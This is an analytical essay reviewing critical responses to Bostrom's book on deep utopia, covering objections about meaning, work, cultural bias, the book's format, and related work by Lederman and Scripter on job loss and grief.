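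Agatonović (2025), in the journal *Humanology*, objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, which has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. If "work" means a job, happy pensioners are evidence against the objection. If it means any demanding activity through which people develop themselves, artificial purpose could provide it. The objection is most plausible if the work must be needed as well as demanding, which is close to Metz's requirement.

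According to Hammerton, Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for very meaningful lives in utopia, but doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. This is one of two gaps Hammerton finds in Bostrom's case, and it means that a reader who already agrees with Metz can keep doing so. Hammerton acknowledges that Bostrom might reply that he never set out to write a technical work on value theory.

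Bostrom also has no method for weighing different kinds of value against one another. He argues that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't establish how much pleasure would make up for a given loss, or whether any amount would. An exact scale might not be needed, since he told Greenberg that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want such a future. That is plausible for someone in constant pain, but less clearly so for someone whose life is already comfortable and full of purpose.

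The Bayesian Investor's review suggests that losing purpose might matter less than Bostrom's readers assume. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer thinks this point, which Bostrom mentions only briefly, is stronger than Bostrom's main arguments. The reviewer also expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would feel very differently about needing a purpose. People who gave up that need after long reflection would, unlike Peer, have reasons for the change. But the existence of such traditions doesn't show that those reasons are good, and Bostrom would still have to argue for them.

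## Did reviewers think deep redundancy was a problem worth studying?

Most reviewers found the question interesting. The economist Robin Hanson was unusual in admitting, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he found it "pretty hard to be motivated" by the question. The more common complaints were that the problem could wait, that the world Bostrom assumes will never exist, and that he wrote a very long book without answering the question.

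### Why study it now?

Hammerton expects many people to regard purpose in a world of futuristic technology as a low priority. Bostrom largely agrees that it is a low priority, but a few philosophers can work on it without taking much away from work on AI safety. A critic who wanted to show that they shouldn't would have to argue that the topic deserves almost no attention.

In the book's opening pages, Bostrom gives two reasons for studying the problem. The first is that civilisation seems to be approaching a "critical juncture", at which people will have to choose what kind of future they want, and they will choose better if they have thought about it beforehand. On Clearer Thinking, he said the book has a "secret purpose", which is to give people in an AI lab, a government or a worldwide deliberation something to read before they decide. He worries that they might otherwise rely on a "cached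 thought" or their mood that day.

These people may not need a view about deep redundancy in particular. They could settle who controls advanced AI and decide later how to spend the centuries that follow, when they might have better advice. Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom himself suggested enhanced humans or a sufficiently advanced AI could one day work out the meaning of life. So the first reason applies mainly to decisions that would be hard to reverse. For example, if a society removed its members' wish for purpose, there might be nobody left who wanted it back.

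The second reason is that deep utopia can serve as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that creates extreme conditions for studying "the elementary constituents of our values". If we imagine nanobots that keep a runner fit, for example, we can separate her love of running from her wish to be healthy. This is the better of the two reasons because it doesn't require anyone to believe the nanobots will exist.

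The comparison with physics does make the method seem more reliable than it is. Physicists can record the results of a collision with instruments, but philosophers have only people's reactions, and an unfamiliar life may repel people just because it is unfamiliar. Bostrom is aware of this. When he discussed AI companions with Greenberg, he granted that many people's first reaction would be "yuck!" He wanted to stay with the discomfort long enough to find out whether it made sense or was a prejudice.

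Hammerton calls both reasons excellent but objects that Bostrom never returns to them, so many readers may finish the book unconvinced that deep redundancy deserves so much attention. He wanted Bostrom to remind readers of the reasons along the way and to explain concretely what each discussion contributed.

The book contains some findings, though readers have to pick them out for themselves. Kirkus Reviews mentions Bostrom's observation that more people cheer a football goal than the eradication of a disease. If that is true, people's passion doesn't depend on how serious a problem is, which is useful to know about people today as well as utopians. A closing chapter that collected a dozen such points would probably have answered most of Hammerton's complaint.

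### Would the problems ever run out?

Calum Chace finds the assumption of a solved world implausible. In the past, every solution revealed several new problems, and he strongly suspects this will continue. He prefers the writer Kevin Kelly's idea of a "protopia", where everything is already very good and gets slightly better every day.

Chace may well be right that problems never run out, but people would still be deeply redundant if machines dealt with whatever problems there were better than people could. In a protopia, new diseases might keep appearing, and an AI system might cure each one within days without consulting a human doctor. Bostrom's point about the billionaires and their yachts was that endless wants don't guarantee jobs, and in the same way an endless supply of problems doesn't guarantee a need for human help. Chace's doubt is a reason not to call such a world "solved", but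 people in it could still be in the post-instrumental condition.

Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like him would stay "rich, at peace, and in full control" of such a world for long. Kirkus Reviews similarly suspects Bostrom of taking optimism "a bit far" when he supposes that a society with the greatest possible technological capability would also be very good. Bostrom can reply that he assumed good governance from the start and that he told Greenberg he wasn't trying to sell utopia.

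That answer protects the conditional argument, but Hanson's point about wealth still matters, because deep redundancy depends on what people can afford as well as on what technology can do. Someone who can't pay for nanobots or a robot nanny still has to run to keep fit and bring up the children. If machines took the jobs and most people got little of the proceeds, those people would be shallowly but not deeply redundant, because they would have no wages but would still have many chores to do. Such a future seems at least as likely as Bostrom's, and the purpose problem would be among the least of people's worries in it.

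Population growth could produce the same result even if the proceeds were shared fairly at first. The worry, which goes back to the economist Thomas Malthus, is that population will grow until wealth per person falls back to a level nobody would call utopian. Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, complains in his *Book review* that Bostrom raises this worry but says too little for readers to judge whether there is a good answer. McCluskey doesn't consider it a strong argument against utopia, but he wants to know how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be.

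McCluskey has little respect for readers who reject the book only because its technology is hard to imagine. The objections he takes seriously are about what people in such a world would want.

### People much like Bostrom

Hanson thinks Bostrom asks the book's question about people close to himself, whom Hanson describes as "leftist academics in rich Western societies". He thinks many other people, past and present, would find much less in the book about how to get what they want, such as honour, the enjoyment of the lamentations of the conquered, or descendants as numerous as the stars.

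Hanson adds that cultures change. He recalls that some people in the Soviet Union apparently hoped to find aliens because they assumed beings that clever would be communists. He thinks it would be just as odd to expect values that hardly existed a few centuries ago to survive into a very distant future. McCluskey likewise thinks Bostrom focuses too much on the current culture of the people who debate utopia and AI, whose values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. Bostrom's brief treatment of Eastern traditions fits that complaint.

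Bostrom shares some of this worry. He told Greenberg that it is hard to form a view of these matters that reflects more than one's "own idiosyncratic upbringing and personality". He also thinks people might have to give up or fundamentally rethink some of their values. But admitting a bias doesn't correct it, and a book meant to prepare people for a worldwide deliberation ought to discuss what most of the world cares about.

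The objection about distant cultures is less damaging than the one about present cultures. If the critical juncture is near, people alive now or soon will make the choice, so it makes sense to start from their values. But those people will include Pentecostals in Lagos and grandmothers in Chengdu as well as philosophers in Oxford.

Some of the values on Hanson's list would help Bostrom. If a warrior's peers respect only a man who fights in person, no robot can win honour for him, so he has a reason to act that technology can't remove. His case is like that of the couple who want their friend to write the wedding speech. A culture of honour might therefore cope with deep redundancy better than a culture of professional achievement. Conquest is harder to accommodate, since good governance would rule it out. Bostrom does include the ambition to have many descendants, but only as a joke. In the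 book's animal fable, as Arena Magazine's Davis recounts it, one character decides he has a moral duty to impregnate as many fertile females as possible.

Davis finds it odd that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. She thinks it is a fantasy that people could rule a solved universe and still have the desires they evolved on the African savanna. In her view, anyone who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to. Hanson, too, is far more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in what someone like him might do among them.

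The book does give some attention to AIs themselves. In one of its stories, a space heater inherits a fortune and becomes superintelligent. According to Alexander's *Book review*, the story ends on the question of whether the heater's trustees should have respected a wish to remain an ordinary heater. Cuthbertson also reports that Bostrom's utopia is meant for any conscious being, including AI. Still, the story is mostly about what others owe the heater, and little of it concerns how a superintelligent heater would spend its time.

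The purpose problem doesn't depend on human weakness. If a woman made herself as intelligent as the machines, they would still be doing everything that needed doing, and she would be no more necessary than before. So Davis's successors could be deeply redundant too. But Bostrom's remedies might not suit them, because a mind with few human attachments may have no grandmother to honour and no friends who want it to speak at their wedding.

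### The cancelled lecture

In the book's last lecture, the crowd spills out of the door, and a dean cancels the talk before the fictional Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life. McCluskey suspected a reference to the Future of Humanity Institute's troubles at Oxford, but found it too cryptic to decipher. Chace called the missing answer a "huge swerve", and noted that Bostrom's own students complain that it "got lost in the literary upholstery".

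The Spectator's reviewer was the least satisfied (*What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?*, 2024). The reviewer liked every part of the book but thought that Bostrom had jammed four or five books into one volume and that they didn't fit together. The reviewer found the problem stimulating to ponder, "but you don't go home with anything". Hammerton enjoyed the playfulness more than he resented it, and thought the format was a worthwhile experiment that didn't fully succeed. He thought readers who wanted another *Superintelligence* would be disappointed, but called the book a timely contribution.

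Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and called Bostrom a "marvelously energetic prose stylist", though the reviewer tired of the students' dialogue after three pages. Bostrom's page for the book also quotes the philosopher Metz, who calls it "brilliant" and "important". An endorsement on a promotional page proves little, but this one is notable because Bostrom concedes that utopian lives would fall short by Metz's theory.

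Bostrom's defence is that he never set out to argue for a thesis. The Spectator quotes him describing his views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed". He had also warned readers that asking someone for the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size, a line Chace enjoyed.

The joke contains a fair point, since the right answer may differ from person to person. Bostrom can still help readers work out their own answers, and he partly does so by setting out his theory of meaning and his five defences. But he needs to tell readers how strong he thinks each defence is, and too often they have to guess. The closest he comes to a conclusion may be a remark that Cuthbertson quotes, that people should look for the best trajectory and not the best state.

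Alexander mostly approved of the book's strange form, but he thought Bostrom should have ended it with a story set in deep utopia, to test whether readers would recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write such a story himself. Bostrom may think he has supplied part of one, since he describes the three friends' way of life as "a fragment of utopia" in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*.

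The people at the lectures do seem to be having a good time. But they attend partly to learn, and they haven't been offered a way to put the knowledge directly into their heads. The fragment comes from a post-work utopia, so Alexander's test still hasn't been met for the deeper kind.

### Grief and the transition

Hammerton, Chace and Kirkus Reviews all use at least one of Bostrom's two terms, and Chace calls the distinction helpful. Bostrom doesn't always separate the two conditions in conversation. When Coda Story's interviewer asked whether humans become redundant even if AI goes well, he replied that nobody would need human labour (shallow redundancy) and that machines could better achieve every practical objective (deep redundancy). He thought people might still have a role as consumers, just as a fully automated Disneyland would still need children to enjoy it.

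The philosopher Harvey Lederman writes about his own dread of the same subject in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. The essay appeared in 2025 on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, and the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters republished it in April 2026. Lederman borrows the word "post-instrumental" and Bostrom's example of parenting, but he doesn't use the terms shallow and deep redundancy. He begins with the fear that everyone will lose their job, then considers a world where no work is needed, and asks at each step whether the loss would make the world worse overall.

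Lederman starts with discovery, which he grew up thinking of as one of the great prizes of life. People can't win that prize if machines discover everything first. But he came to think that being first matters less than what a discovery brings about. If it turned out that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved so many people.

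That defence isn't enough for deep redundancy, in which nobody would need Fleming's help either. So Lederman turns to service, meaning work that meets other people's needs. He accepts that service is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss. But he thinks something could make up for it, partly because most jobs are bad, and partly because he thinks it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering on the grounds that it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

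That leaves grief, where Lederman adds something to Bostrom. He compares a world without needed work to Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Its dialects, which have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, are dying out. The old people mourn them without wanting to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Someone could reasonably grieve for needed work in the same way, while believing that the world was better without it. This kind of grief, which is compatible with Bostrom's optimism, may be what many people feel when deep utopia seems terrible to them.

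The valley lost only one way of life, though, and its young people left for others in which they were still useful. Deep redundancy would leave people no such alternative. Lederman's comparison shows that grief over a change doesn't prove the new world is worse, but it can't show that a post-instrumental world would be better.

He also questions Bostrom's argument about parenting, replying that much of a parent's care meets small needs and that the value of people helping one another might outweigh the drawback of doing it slightly worse than a robot. This seems right for a grazed knee, but it would be harder to say about a child with a serious illness, whom the robot could nurse much better.

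In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (AI & Society, 2026), Scripter sorts worries about AI by when they would arise. Some concern how AI is already changing tasks in the workplace. Others concern a distant future in which hardly any activity is necessary, for which Scripter cites Bostrom and the philosopher John Danaher. The paper is about the years in between, when many people have lost their jobs but society is still organized around having a job.

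Danaher and others argue that people who lose their jobs can find meaning, and perhaps more of it, in hobbies, families and clubs. Scripter grants that these sources exist but denies that everyone can switch to them. While most people still work, a person without a job may lose status and routine, and come to see themselves as a freeloader. People have also built their identities around particular kinds of work over many years, so a 58-year-old typesetter who loses the trade can't replace it with watercolours just because painting is worthwhile.

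Scripter accepts Bostrom's point that these harms might not arise in a world where nobody had worked for a long time. But the harms complicate the description of shallow redundancy as the "relatively superficial" problem. It may be easier for a philosopher to answer than deep redundancy, but it could be much more painful for the people who lose their jobs first, and they would face it long before deep redundancy became a concern.
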